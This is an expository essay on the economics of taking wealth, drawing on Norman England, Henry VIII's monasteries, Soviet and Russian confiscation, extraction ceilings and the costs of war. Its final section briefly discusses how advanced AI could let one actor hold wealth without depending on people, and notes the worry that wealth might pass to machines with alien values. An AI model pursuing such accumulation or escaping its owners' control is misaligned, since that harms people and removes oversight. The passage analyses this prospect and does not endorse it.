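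Rome benefited from its enemies' failure to fight together. Carthage and Macedon allied against it in 215 BCE but never joined forces in battle, and Rome defeated them separately. Napoleon conquered much of Europe and made the defeated countries help pay for his armies. He beat several coalitions before one drove him from power in 1814, and another defeated him at Waterloo the next year. The victors then made France pay them 18 to 21 percent of one year's output.

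By late 1941 Germany controlled most of continental Europe, but its conquests had also brought it into war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. The American economy alone was larger than those of Germany, Italy and Japan combined. Resistance within the occupied countries of western Europe had done little to stop Germany from extracting wealth, as Liberman argued, but Allied armies ended the extraction.

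Outside powers could also end an occupation without fighting the occupier. Britain and the United States put financial pressure on France to leave the Ruhr. Japan drove the Dutch out of Indonesia, and after Japan surrendered in 1945, Indonesian nationalists declared independence. The Dutch sent an army to retake the colony but gave it up in 1949 after the United States threatened to cut off aid.

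The Soviet Union lost its empire without a military defeat. Brooks argues that its leaders let Eastern Europe go largely because it cost too much to keep. Part of the expense came from competing with NATO, a much richer alliance. In 1989, mass protests across the region also showed how little support the satellite governments had.

Iraq tried to take a smaller but very rich economy when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Kuwait's wealth came mostly from oil fields, which cannot be moved abroad and need little innovation to exploit, so Brooks's arguments against the profitability of conquest largely did not apply. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out within seven months.

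## Expropriation by rulers inside their own countries

A ruler who confiscates property inside his own country seldom provokes a foreign coalition like those that drove the Germans out of France and the Iraqis out of Kuwait, and he already commands the courts, the police and the tax records. William the Conqueror and the Soviet leaders each took more than half of their country's main assets. Henry VIII and the present Russian government took much less, but their seizures show how quickly confiscated property can pass to other people.

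### Norman England

William of Normandy invaded England in 1066, but he claimed to be its lawful king and took most of the land in that role over the next twenty years. In 1086 his officials surveyed the country south of the river Tees. Their survey, Domesday Book, records who held nearly every estate before and after the conquest and how much each was worth to its lord per year.

Historians have struggled to add these entries up, because Domesday Book assigns about 29,000 pieces of property to people who share some 1,800 names. In *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, Baxter and Lewis work out which entries probably refer to the same person and give provisional totals. In 1066 King Edward held 12 percent of all landed income. By 1086 William held 23 percent, or 21 percent excluding his subtenants' land. The share held by people who had lived in England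 before the conquest had fallen to about 8 percent.

The other 92 percent includes the estates William inherited from Edward and the land of the churches, which held roughly a quarter of the total and mostly kept it under foreign bishops and abbots. Lay owners lost the remainder, somewhat more than half of all landed income. The king's share rose by only 11 percentage points, so he kept about a fifth of what they lost, and his followers got the rest.

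William could hardly have kept more, because a few thousand Normans had to hold down a country of perhaps two million people, and they had come for land. Baxter and Lewis calculate that about 150 people, including William, held nine tenths of landed income, and the others held their share directly from him. William and the five richest lords, two of whom were his half-brothers, controlled 38 percent.

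Baxter and Lewis argue that closeness to William decided who got what, based partly on the fact that the richest lords also witnessed his charters most regularly. They compare the 150 lords with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is suggestive at best, since these lords did not live together like Dunbar's villagers. Rich men also had good reasons to attend court whatever the king thought of them.

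Historians also disagree about how much of this William controlled. Frank Stenton thought William directed an orderly redistribution, while Robin Fleming described a "kleptocracy" in which Norman lords seized a good deal of land for themselves rather than receiving it from the king. Domesday Book's records of lordship before 1066 are too patchy to settle the matter.

William kept a claim on the land he granted. Every lord held his estates from the king, directly or through another lord. When a lord who held land directly from the king died, the land returned to royal control until the heir paid for it. By the reign of William's son Henry I, about a third of royal revenue came from such payments and similar rights. A ruler who grants land on these terms loses less than one who gives it away outright, but the grant still gives the recipient the means to rebel. William's half-brother Odo, one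 of the richest men in England, led a revolt against the next king in 1088.

The total value of the estates rose by 8 percent between 1066 and 1086. These values measured the lords' income, not the country's output, so some of the increase may have come from the new lords demanding more from their peasants. William's army devastated much of Yorkshire in the winter of 1069–70, and many estates there were still worth little or nothing in 1086.

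### The English monasteries

The next transfer of wealth on this scale came almost five centuries later, when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, according to Peyton (2020) in *The Dissolution of the English Monasteries*. England and Wales had around 825 monasteries in 1530. Peyton cites estimates that they held 5 to 16 percent of English land, while Hare (2003), in *Recycling the Monastic building*, gives about a fifth. Many books give a third, but that figure includes cathedrals and parish churches. The monasteries' revenues were about £130,000 a year, probably twice what the Crown received from its own estates, according to Property Chronicle, so Henry could have tripled his income from land by keeping everything.

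Henry VIII began dissolving England's monasteries with a survey of church income in 1535. The next year Parliament gave him every monastery worth less than £200 a year, though he closed only 30 percent of these houses immediately and let others buy or plead for a delay. More than 10,000 people rebelled in Lincolnshire, and a larger revolt spread across the north. Peyton finds that revolts were more likely in counties where small houses of small religious orders held more of the wealth. Monks from large orders could move to another house, but those from small orders often had nowhere to go. After defeating the rebels, the Crown executed several abbots and pressed the large monasteries to surrender, and by 1540 no monasteries were left.

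Henry gave some of the land to courtiers and officials, including Richard Rich, who ran the office that managed it. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) cites estimates that such gifts made up about 15 percent of the monastic land in Leicestershire and 25 percent in Devon. The Crown had meant to lease out the rest, but it had too few officials to manage so many estates, and in 1543 it needed cash for a war with France. It sold two thirds of the land between 1543 and 1547 and nearly all of it by 1558.

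The local figures fit sales better than gifts, although Property Chronicle describes the two thirds as gifts, which would have cost the Crown far more. At the usual price of 20 years' income, all the monastic property would have fetched about £2.6 million. Henry spent the proceeds on war, but buyers were paying 40 years' income for such land by 1600, so a more patient king would have done much better.

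If the Crown still held a third of the land in 1547, it had lost about 15 percent of its holdings a year since the last monasteries closed. The earlier formula for a taker's final share implies that a ruler losing wealth at that rate can hold half of an economy only by seizing more than 15 percent of everyone else's wealth every year, and Henry had already run out of monasteries to seize.

The confiscation may even have helped the economy in the long run. Tenants on much other land held perpetual rights at fixed rents, an arrangement called copyhold of inheritance. An owner who improved such land could not raise the rent, and a tenant who left for a town gave up a valuable right. Monasteries had resisted these tenancies, so few existed on their land when it came onto the market.

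Heldring and colleagues compared about 16,000 parishes, though not every type of record survives for every parish. In 1831 the share of men working in industry was 1.6 percentage points higher where monasteries had owned property, against an average of 21 percent, and the share in agriculture was 2.5 points lower. These parishes also had more textile mills and more agricultural patents. The comparison adjusts for soil, earlier incomes and distance to coal, but monasteries did not choose their land at random, and some other advantage could explain part of the difference.

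Peyton repeated the analysis with whole counties and found no effect. He attributes this to landowners building mills on former monastic estates instead of a few miles away, which would produce a difference between parishes without making the country any more industrial. But he had only a few dozen counties and could easily have missed an effect this small.

The Crown gained little from later growth on land it no longer owned. Heldring and colleagues report that the gentry, landowners below the rank of the great nobles, increased their share of England's land from 25 percent in 1436 to 45–50 percent in 1688. Over the same period, the combined share of Church and Crown fell from 25–35 percent to 5–10 percent.

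### The Soviet Union

The Bolsheviks nationalized land, banks and large factories soon after they seized power in 1917. According to *Some Details of Growth*, industrial output in 1920 was apparently less than a fifth of its 1916 level. The civil war caused much of this collapse, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of confiscation alone. In 1921 Lenin allowed private trade and small businesses again, and industry recovered quickly.

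Stalin reversed this policy. From the end of 1929 his government forced 25 million peasant farms into collectives that had to deliver grain to the state. *The Soviet economy* (Davies, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes the state he built as almost the only owner of land, productive capital and housing, and almost the only employer. By 1937, about twenty years after the revolution, roughly 93 percent of peasant households belonged to collective farms, though they kept small plots and a few animals of their own.

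Soviet officials kept seizing grain after poor harvests in 1931 and 1932, and up to six million people died in the famine that followed. Later in the decade, Stalin's purges killed, deported or imprisoned millions more. He was trying to remove enemies and anyone who might become one.

Total output in 1939 was twice what the same territory had produced in 1913, and output per person was 60 percent higher. Davies and colleagues point out that the whole rise in output per person came between 1932, the low point of the famine, and 1937, when the purges were spreading.

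Economists still dispute whether Stalin's policies made Russia's economy grow more than it would have otherwise. The economic historian Robert Allen argued in *Farm to Factory* that the Soviet Union was one of the most successful developing countries of the twentieth century. Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, an interview with the economist Sergei Guriev, explains the main reason to expect large gains. When Stalin's industrialization drive began, agriculture employed 87 percent of workers but produced only 48 percent of output. A worker outside agriculture therefore produced more than seven times as much as one on a farm. Moving 20 percent of all workers from farms to other industries should have raised total output by 69 percent.

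That calculation assumes that workers in each sector remain as productive as before. Guriev and his coauthors find that productivity fell well below its earlier trend in both sectors, so Stalin's economy grew only slightly faster than the Tsarist economy would have if it had continued. They also estimate that Russia would have done much better under the policies of Japan, which had been about as rich as Russia before 1913.

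An earlier version, *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, expressed the result in terms of consumption. It estimated that Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption from 1928 to 1940, and better off by 16 percent after 1941. For someone born in 1928, the net loss was 1 percent, not counting the repression. All these figures depend on a model of how the Tsarist economy would have developed without the revolution, which nobody can check.

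Stalin, however, wanted steel and tanks rather than consumption. Civilian industry grew by about 10 percent a year between 1928 and 1940, and arms production grew much faster. A ruler who seizes resources to produce such goods can get more of them while the economy as a whole does badly.

Unlike William, Stalin did not have to share ownership with his supporters, but he had to administer everything he had taken. The state set quotas, paid bonuses, punished lateness and ran a vast system of forced labor. Davies and colleagues argue that punishment was so unpredictable that people put effort into protecting themselves instead of producing. Yet the system survived famine in 1933 and 1947 and a German invasion in 1941. It collapsed only when the central political institutions fell apart after 1987.

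### How the state lost its property

*From Communism to Capitalism* (Novokmet, Piketty and colleagues, 2018) reports that the public share of Russia's national wealth fell from between 70 and 80 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2015. Most of the fall came between 1990 and 2000, when net public wealth dropped from about 300 percent of a year's national income to 70 percent. Relative to income, it declined by roughly 13 percent a year, close to the rate at which Henry VIII disposed of the monasteries.

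Russia's new government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers collected huge numbers of them. Other insiders bought companies through favorable deals with officials. By 2015 Russians held wealth abroad worth about 85 percent of national income. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that the richest 1 percent received more than two thirds of all income growth between 1989 and 2016, while the poorer half of the population lost income.

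China's government, by contrast, lost its dominant share of the country's wealth even though public wealth grew almost as fast as the economy from 1978 to 2015. Public wealth was a little over 250 percent of national income at the start of that period and about 230 percent at the end. Private wealth rose from 110 percent of national income to 490 percent, so the public share fell from about 70 percent to about a third. The government transferred housing and company shares to private owners, and rising house prices also account for part of the increase in private wealth.

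### Was the Soviet state one actor?

The Soviet state nominally owned more than half of its country's wealth for about sixty years, longer than any other taker discussed so far. Whether this counts as dominance depends on whether the state behaved like a single owner.

In the 1930s Stalin's government came close to full control of the Soviet economy. Within twelve years it moved nearly one in five workers from farming into industry, and no court, parliament or shareholder could object. Its control over details was much weaker. A factory manager who beat his quota usually got a higher one the next year, so he had reason to hide how much his factory could produce. Officials and workers also traded goods on illegal markets.

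Stalin also could not leave the country to an heir. After he died in 1953, his colleagues had his former police chief shot, released many of his prisoners and shared power among themselves. Later leaders needed the support of senior party officials, who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Under Leonid Brezhnev, many ministers and regional party chiefs kept their posts for a decade or more and ran their ministries and regions almost as private domains. When the central government weakened, the leaders of the Soviet republics claimed the property on their territory, and many managers became owners of the firms they had managed.

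It therefore seems fair to treat the Soviet state as one actor from about 1930 to 1953, at least in its decisions about investment and war, and as a coalition after that. Less of the wealth served the rulers' own purposes than the state's legal ownership suggests. State-owned apartment blocks, for example, housed families who would have wanted housing under any government.

### Yukos and wartime confiscation

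In 1995 and 1996 a bank controlled by the businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired 78 percent of the state oil company Yukos for about $310 million. By 2003 Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and investors valued it at more than $30 billion. Khodorkovsky was funding opposition parties when police arrested him in October of that year.

The government then billed Yukos for more than $27 billion in back taxes and penalties. In December 2004 it auctioned the company's main oil-producing unit for $9.35 billion to an unknown firm. The state oil company Rosneft bought that firm within days, and acquired most of Yukos's remaining assets after Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

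The seizure of Yukos took about four years. The company had been worth roughly 7 percent of Russia's yearly output, so if national wealth was four or five times output, the state took less than 2 percent of national wealth. By 2013 state companies produced more than half of Russia's oil, but they had bought much of that capacity. Gazprom paid $13 billion for the oil company Sibneft in 2005, and Rosneft paid about $55 billion for TNK-BP in 2013. Such purchases increased the state's control over oil without making the state much richer.

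Growth in Russian oil output slowed from about 9 percent in 2004 to between 2 and 3 percent in 2005. The attack on Yukos probably contributed, though higher oil taxes and the end of easy gains from old Soviet fields did too. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal in October 2025. Russia has refused to pay. If the shareholders collect the full award by seizing Russian property abroad, Russia will lose more than Yukos was worth when the state arrested Khodorkovsky.

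Confiscation in Russia became much more common after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Foreign companies that wanted to leave had to sell at a large discount and pay part of the price to the state. In July 2023 the government took control of the Russian business of the French food company Danone and put a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov in charge. Russian owners also lost property, often because prosecutors challenged 1990s privatizations or accused the owners of corruption or foreign ties. In 2025 the state seized Moscow's Domodedovo airport and a controlling stake in one of the country's largest gold producers.

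The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in July 2025 that the authorities had confiscated assets worth 3.9 trillion rubles, or about $50 billion, in three years. That is about 2 percent of one year's output. On the same assumption about national wealth, the state seized about 0.15 percent of wealth a year, far too little to make it dominant again. It has also resold many of these companies, some to businessmen well connected to the government. The buyers have a stake in the regime, much as William's lords did, but they also know that it can confiscate their property on similar grounds.

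### Paying supporters or running everything

| Taker | Taken | Time needed | Kept | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William I | Over half of landed income | About 20 years | About a fifth of it | Unclear overall, ruinous in parts of the north |
| Henry VIII | 5 to 20% of England's land | 4 years | At most a third after 7 years, almost nothing after 18 | Perhaps more industry in some parishes, centuries later |
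| Soviet state | Nearly all land and productive capital | About 20 years | Most of it for about 60 years | Two collapses, rapid growth from 1932 to 1937, lasting damage to incentives |
| Russian state (Yukos) | Less than 2% of national wealth | About 4 years | Most of it so far | Slower growth in oil output, partly for other reasons |

Seizing the property took between four and about twenty years, compared with the century or more that a small actor would need with a constant 3-point lead in growth. In William's case, most of the leakage was payment to supporters. In the share equation, a ruler who gives four fifths of each seizure to his followers has an effective seizure rate one fifth of the rate at which his victims lose wealth. If they lose 5 percent of their wealth a year, he gains 1 percent of it.

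The Soviet leaders avoided most of this leakage by refusing to let anyone else own much. Enforcing this required officials and police, people worked less hard, and the leaders kept the property only as long as their subordinates obeyed. Yukos was much easier to keep, because a single state company could run its oil fields and the government still collected taxes from a mostly private economy.

None of these rulers came close to dominating the world economy. England had less than 1 percent of the world's people in both 1086 and 1540. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the Soviet Union produced between 9 and 10 percent of world output in both 1950 and 1973. If the country's share of world wealth was similar, the Soviet state, which owned three quarters of everything in the country, held about 7 percent of the world's wealth. The Soviet Union also took goods and equipment from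 Eastern Europe after the war, but not enough to change that share much. By 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up, its share of world output had fallen to about 7 percent because other economies had grown faster.

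## What statistics over many cases show

Rome, the East India Company and the Soviet Union are famous because they took so much, so they are a poor guide to how much takers usually get. Economists and political scientists have collected data that includes uneventful years, failed attacks and countries that nobody conquered. Much of the older data is guesswork, but it puts some limits on what taking has achieved.

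### The largest shares of world output

Angus Maddison estimated the output of most of the world's economies over two thousand years, and the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023) continues this work for 169 countries. In Maddison's own figures, no state or empire produced more than about a third of world output.

| Territory | Share of world output | Central government's revenue or spending as a share of world output |
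|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, first or second century | 24 to 39% | 1 to 3% |
| Han China, about 2 CE | About 26% | At most 3% |
| Qing China, 1820 | About 33% | Probably about 1% |
| British Empire, 1870 | About 23% | About 1%, for the government in London |
| United States, 1950 | About 27% | About 4% |

The upper figure for Rome and the whole last column are rough calculations, not Maddison's. Maddison gave the Roman Empire about 44 million people in 14 CE and a quarter of world output. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025), in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, accept a population of 75 million in 165 CE, with an average income 2.25 times a modest subsistence standard. If the world had 250 million people and those outside the empire averaged between 1.5 and 2 times that standard, Rome produced 33 to 39 percent of world output. If the world had only 190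 million people, Rome's share could come close to half, but demographers who estimate such a low world population usually estimate a smaller Roman population too.

The Chinese figure for 1820 depends on how economists convert old incomes into common prices. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, compare three conversion methods and the bias each introduces. If Maddison's prices overstate Chinese incomes by a fifth relative to everyone else's, China's share falls from 33 to 29 percent. The American share was probably higher in 1945 than in 1950, because the war had devastated much of Europe and Asia, but nobody has a reliable world total for 1945.

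A territory's output is very different from the amount its ruler controls. Roman taxes were about 5 to 7 percent of the empire's output, and about two thirds of public spending went to the army. Alfani and colleagues put the emperor's own income at 0.28 percent of the empire's total. Even if Rome produced a third of world output, its emperor received only about a thousandth of the world's income. The Han emperor received 0.65 percent of his empire's income, more than twice the Roman emperor's share of Rome's.

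The British Empire came to produce nearly a quarter of world output, mostly through conquest. In 1870 India produced about 12 percent of the total and the United Kingdom about 9. By 1913 the empire had added large parts of Africa, yet its share had slipped to about a fifth, mainly because India's had fallen to 7.5 percent. An empire that holds territory with a slow-growing economy has to keep conquering to maintain its share. Over the same period the United States' share rose from about 9 percent to 19 through immigration and growth at home, though on land it had largely taken from Native Americans.

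### The ceiling on extraction

A ruler who wants his subjects to survive has to leave them enough to live on. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011) turned this into a measurable limit, the inequality possibility frontier. If 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive, keeping them all alive takes 1,000 units. A tiny elite could therefore take at most half of a total income of 2,000, but less than 5 percent of a total income of 1,050.

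In general, if average income is *a* times subsistence, survival uses up a fraction 1/*a* of all income. The elite can take at most

1 − 1/*a*.

This ceiling is 50 percent when *a* is 2, 90 percent when it is 10, and 95 percent when it is 20, so growth raises it quickly in a poor society and hardly at all in a rich one. When the elite is very small, the same formula gives the highest possible Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from zero, when everyone has the same income, to 100 percent, when one person has all the income.

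So nobody can hold more than half of a society's income for long if the average is below twice subsistence. Some of the societies that Milanovic and colleagues studied were that poor. Their averages ranged from about 1.5 to 6.8 times a subsistence income of $300 a year in 1990 prices. But the limit applies only to income, so one family could own all the land in a very poor country, and thus dominate its wealth, while letting the tenants eat most of the harvest. The limit also doesn't apply if the taker no longer needs its victims alive.

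The extraction ratio is a society's actual Gini coefficient divided by the highest one possible if everyone receives at least a subsistence income. Milanovic and colleagues calculated it for 28 societies, from Rome in 14 CE to British India in 1947, and found an average of 77 percent. For the modern countries that cover roughly the same territories, the ratio is 44 percent. The average Gini fell much less, from 45.7 percent to 41.1 percent, so most of the fall in the extraction ratio came from a higher maximum. A Gini of 45 percent is 90 percent of the maximum when average income is twice subsistence, but only half of the maximum when average income is ten times subsistence.

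The ratio did not fall steadily as countries grew. In England and Wales it dropped from about 69 percent in 1290 to 55 percent in 1759, then rose to almost 61 percent by 1801, in the early decades of industrialization. The Dutch ratio fell from 72 to 68 percent between 1732 and 1808, while average income also fell. Around 2000 the ratio was near 40 percent in the United States and below 28 percent in Sweden, but a little over 60 percent in Brazil and South Africa.

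Four societies were at or above the supposed maximum: Mughal India in 1750 (113 percent), New Spain, roughly Mexico, around 1790 (106 percent), and the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927 (both about 100 percent). Milanovic and colleagues class all four as colonies. The ratio can exceed 100 percent because people can live below subsistence for a while by borrowing or selling what they own, and some starve. The estimates may also be wrong, since the ratio combines two uncertain numbers and an error in either can push it above 100.

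Alfani and colleagues applied the method to ancient empires.

| Empire | Average income as a multiple of bare subsistence | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini | Extraction ratio | Income share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman, about 165 CE | 3.0 | 67% | 46% | 69% | 19% |
| Han, about 2 CE | 2.5 | 60% | 48% | 80% | 26% |
| Aztec, about 1492 | 2.3 | 57% | 50% | 89% | 42% |

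Rome was the richest and least extractive of the three. Alfani and colleagues attribute its difference from Han China partly to how each empire treated local elites. Rome shared power and income with them, and its armies spent tax money in poor frontier provinces. The Han dynasty distrusted local elites and, on at least six occasions, forced wealthy families to move to the capital region, where average income was about 70 percent above the average for the empire.

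High extraction may also have made empires more fragile. Alfani and colleagues note that the Aztec provinces with the highest extraction were the ones that rebelled and joined the Spanish. In China, the official Wang Mang seized the throne in 9 CE and tried to redistribute land, but great landowners resisted, famines and floods followed, and peasants revolted. Three empires are too few to establish a pattern, and each had many other problems. If the pattern is real, a ruler who extracts more also faces a higher leakage rate.

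These ratios don't measure what any one actor took. In Rome about 290,000 elite households shared 23 percent of all income, so an empire can be close to its ceiling even when nobody is close to dominating it. The ratios also count income from trade and skilled work together with rents and tribute. They show that elites in growing economies rarely took as much as the ceiling allowed, but they don't show whether subjects stopped them or the elites found better ways to get rich.

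### What wars cost

The ceiling is based on a given level of income for a society, but the struggle to control that income also reduces it. Skaperdas and Vaidya compare such losses with those from tax distortions, which reduce output by 0.5 to 2.5 percent in the estimates they cite. They report that countries at war lose a cumulative 13 percent of GDP over ten years, and countries in civil wars lose 20 percent.

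Those figures come from Benmelech and Monteiro's *The Economic Consequences of War* (2025). The October 2025 version covers 135 conflicts and 115 countries and puts the average fall in GDP at 12 percent, while the National Bureau of Economic Research version gives 115 conflicts, 145 countries and 13 percent. The October counts are probably right, since Kellogg Insight's *The economic shocks of war* also gives 135 wars and 115 countries, and the one-point difference in the GDP estimates hardly matters.

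Benmelech and Monteiro found that GDP falls by 12 or 13 percent and has not recovered a decade later. If it stayed 13 percent lower for ten years, the cumulative loss would be 130 percent of one year's output.

S. Brock Blomberg and Gregory Hess measured the damage in lost consumption instead of lost GDP. Skaperdas and Vaidya report that Blomberg and Hess estimated that conflict cost the average country about 8 percent of consumption over thirty years, and many poor countries about half. This is roughly the share of their consumption that people would permanently give up to live in peace. It can't be added to a loss of GDP, because the two overlap. One advantage of measuring consumption is that it excludes weapons, while GDP counts a tank as output just as it counts a tractor.

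Estimates for civil wars alone vary widely. One that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite is an average reduction in GDP of 9.1 percent, and another is a yearly loss of 17.5 percent of GDP per person. Slow growth also makes civil war more likely, so a simple comparison of countries at war and at peace would overstate how much war reduces GDP. Some places recover fully. Twenty-five years after the American bombing of Vietnam, the most heavily bombed regions were no poorer than the others.

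A would-be conqueror's economic losses depend heavily on where the fighting happens. *Price of War* estimates that a war of average intensity cuts output by almost 10 percent in the country where it is fought and does some harm to neighbors and trading partners. The IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026) estimates a loss of about 7 percent over five years, according to The Financial Express' *Wars impose deep and prolonged economic costs on countries, IMF research finds*. Countries that fight abroad can avoid large losses, according to Business Day's *Wars slash output and leave decade-long economic scars, IMF warns* (2026).

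Kellogg Insight, by contrast, reports lasting damage to both winners and losers. Both findings can be true, because many winners also fight on their own soil. If a winner's own country escapes the fighting, the destruction alone raises its share of output only slightly. For two countries that start with equal output, a 10 percent fall in the victim's output raises the attacker's share of their combined output from 50 to 52.6 percent.

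Losses of this size would not make conquest unprofitable by themselves. A conqueror who could have extracted 20 from a country producing 100 would still get 17.4 if the war cut the country's output by 13 percent. The cost of the campaign can easily be larger. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes estimated that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, in which the United States annexed no territory, would cost it $4 trillion to $6 trillion, or 25 to 40 percent of a year's output.

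Predators can also do lasting damage without a war. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of Apulia and Basilicata, two regions in southern Italy where mafia activity rose suddenly in the 1970s. Output per person through 2007 was 16 percent lower than in a comparison region built from similar parts of Italy, mostly because private investment fell. If the gap built up over the whole 32 years, annual growth was about half a percentage point lower. Peace Science Digest summarizes a study that found world output would have been 12 percent higher on average without violent conflict since 1970.

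### How often states conquer

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts how often states die, meaning they formally lose control of their foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently during that period. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, often after nationalist resistance, so conquerors often lose the territory they take.

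In October 2022, The Economist measured conquest by population. In a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, perhaps 1 percent of the world's people got new rulers through conquest. Suppose a single conqueror had made all of these conquests and taken everything owned by the conquered people, who had average wealth. Starting with 1 percent of the world's wealth, it would have needed 490 years to reach half at this rate, or almost a thousand if it later lost half of its gains.

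Conquerors expand in bursts, which an average like this doesn't show. It also leaves out most of the Second World War, when Germany and Japan took far more than 1 percent in a few years. Conquest can also make further conquest easier. In Europe between 1490 and 1790, states that had grown through war tended to grow further, as high cumulativity would produce, but none came to control the continent.

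After 1945 large conquests nearly stopped. The Economist found that in the 40 years to 2022, excluding Ukraine, fewer than 100,000 people changed rulers through conquest, or about 0.001 percent of the world's population. The political scientist Dan Altman collected data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for a book, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). States now rarely try to conquer a whole country. More often they seize a small area quickly and try to avoid a war over it, a tactic called a fait accompli.

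Fazal attributes the decline in large conquests mainly to a norm against taking territory by force. The United States promoted the norm after 1945 and helped write it into the UN Charter, and new states adopted it because it protected them. In *Might Unmakes Right*, the lawyers Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) trace the norm to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as a tool of policy. The pact did not stop the conquests of the 1930s, but its defenders can reply that a rule needs time and a powerful state willing to enforce it.

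Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm against conquest explains much. If states had come to reject all seizures of territory, attempts to take small areas with few people and no garrison should have declined too, but they have not. Altman concludes that states avoid actions likely to start a war, whether or not those actions change a border. This is a strong argument against a general taboo, but a weaker one against a narrower norm that forbids conquering a whole country, because that kind of conquest did become rare.

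The Economist gives more weight to costs and benefits. It points to the flight of skilled workers, which Brooks also stressed, and adds open trade and nuclear weapons. Trade gives countries access to resources that they once had to conquer, and nuclear weapons have made war between great powers far more dangerous. On this view, land with valuable natural resources should still be tempting to conquer. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite some evidence for this. Conflict between two countries is about three times as likely when only one of them has oil and the oil lies very near the border as when neither has any.

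Many recent seizures of territory had little to do with wealth. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of disputed land mostly doesn't explain attempts to seize it since 1945. They suspect that military officers often seize territory to advance their careers. Such seizures can start wars but won't make anyone dominant.

We can't tell from the timing which explanation is right. The UN Charter, nuclear weapons and American leadership all arrived within a few years of one another, and freer trade and the independence of most colonies followed soon after. The world went through this change only once, so there is no comparison group of countries that had nuclear weapons without the Charter.

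Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was the first large conquest since the late 1970s, and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much bigger attempt. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm against conquest as crumbling and warns that other powers may copy Russia if it keeps the territory it has taken. Hathaway and Shapiro write that President Trump's threats to take territory by force have also weakened the norm.

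Conflict in general has increased. According to Business Day, more than 35 countries had fighting on their territory in 2024, and about 45 percent of the world's people lived in countries affected by conflict. But most of this fighting was not over one state trying to annex another's land. Even the occupied part of Ukraine probably holds fewer than 6 million people, or less than 0.1 percent of the world's population. That is under a tenth of what conquerors took in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. By 2026 the taboo against conquest looked weaker than at any time since 1945, but the amount of territory changing hands was still small.

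### Missing cases and too few powers

Altman counts attempts at conquest, so his data include failures that a list of famous cases would leave out. They can't include governments that considered an attack and decided against it, the cases where deterrence worked best. If only states with good prospects attack, the success rate among attempts will overstate how easy conquest would be for an average state.

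Records of income have a similar gap. Societies that left enough evidence to calculate an extraction ratio usually had officials who counted and taxed people, so loosely governed peoples hardly appear in the data. Milanovic and colleagues used figures for China in 1880 that divide several hundred million people into just three classes, whereas a 1427 census of Tuscany covers almost 10,000 households. Alfani and colleagues had no direct records of regional income in the ancient empires, so they inferred it largely from how urban each Roman province was and how densely populated each Chinese one was.

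The main problem with the evidence on peak shares is that there are so few cases. By most estimates, none of the five powers in the first table reached half of world output. But if each had had a 45 percent chance of getting there, all five would still have failed about one time in twenty. With ten such powers, the same would be true if each had a chance of about 26 percent. Some of these powers also never had a real chance. Rome and Han China each held perhaps a quarter or more of world output, and neither could have sent an army to the other.

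## Projections about advanced AI and space resources

Everyone who has tried to dominate an economy has depended on other people. William the Conqueror gave most of the land he took to his followers, and Stalin could not choose his successor. Some researchers expect advanced AI to reduce this dependence, because machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and heirs. Most of their arguments concern outgrowing, which means becoming dominant by growing faster than everyone else without taking what others hold. Nobody has observed an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, so every projection about one includes some guesswork.

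### Fortunes that need no workers

Christiano argued that machine intelligence could weaken all four of the forces that have dispersed great fortunes: changing values, wages, confiscation and death.

In one imagined future, machines are so cheap that human wages fall below what a person needs to live. The machines' owners could decide what each new generation of machines values, which parents can't do with their children. Someone with 1 percent of all resources would own about 1 percent of the machines, and so receive about 1 percent of both labor and capital income. Owners could also leave their wealth to a machine that shared their aims exactly, and copies of it could manage the fortune indefinitely.

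The argument is weakest on confiscation. Christiano suggested that machines might win political representation, and that machines sharing their owner's aims would protect the owner's wealth. But people may never let rich people's machines vote, and a government could tax robots much as it taxes land. His point about shared aims assumes that owners can reliably control their machines' goals, which AI developers still cannot do. Christiano himself worried that much of the world's wealth might pass to machines with values alien to ours.

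If he is right, the baseline in which shares never change would become fairly realistic. Constant shares would preserve a large fortune but not make a small one large. A predator could gain more from the same change. In the simplest share equation, an actor that seizes 1 percent of others' wealth a year and loses 5 percent of its own levels off at 17 percent of total wealth. If machines cut its losses to 0.5 percent a year, it would level off at 67 percent.

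*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, makes a newer version of the argument. It points out that accumulating capital used to limit itself, because extra tools are worth little without extra workers to use them. If robots can use the tools, nearly all income could go to capital, and the people who save most and earn the highest returns would own a growing share of it. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment that makes their underused workers more productive. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person.

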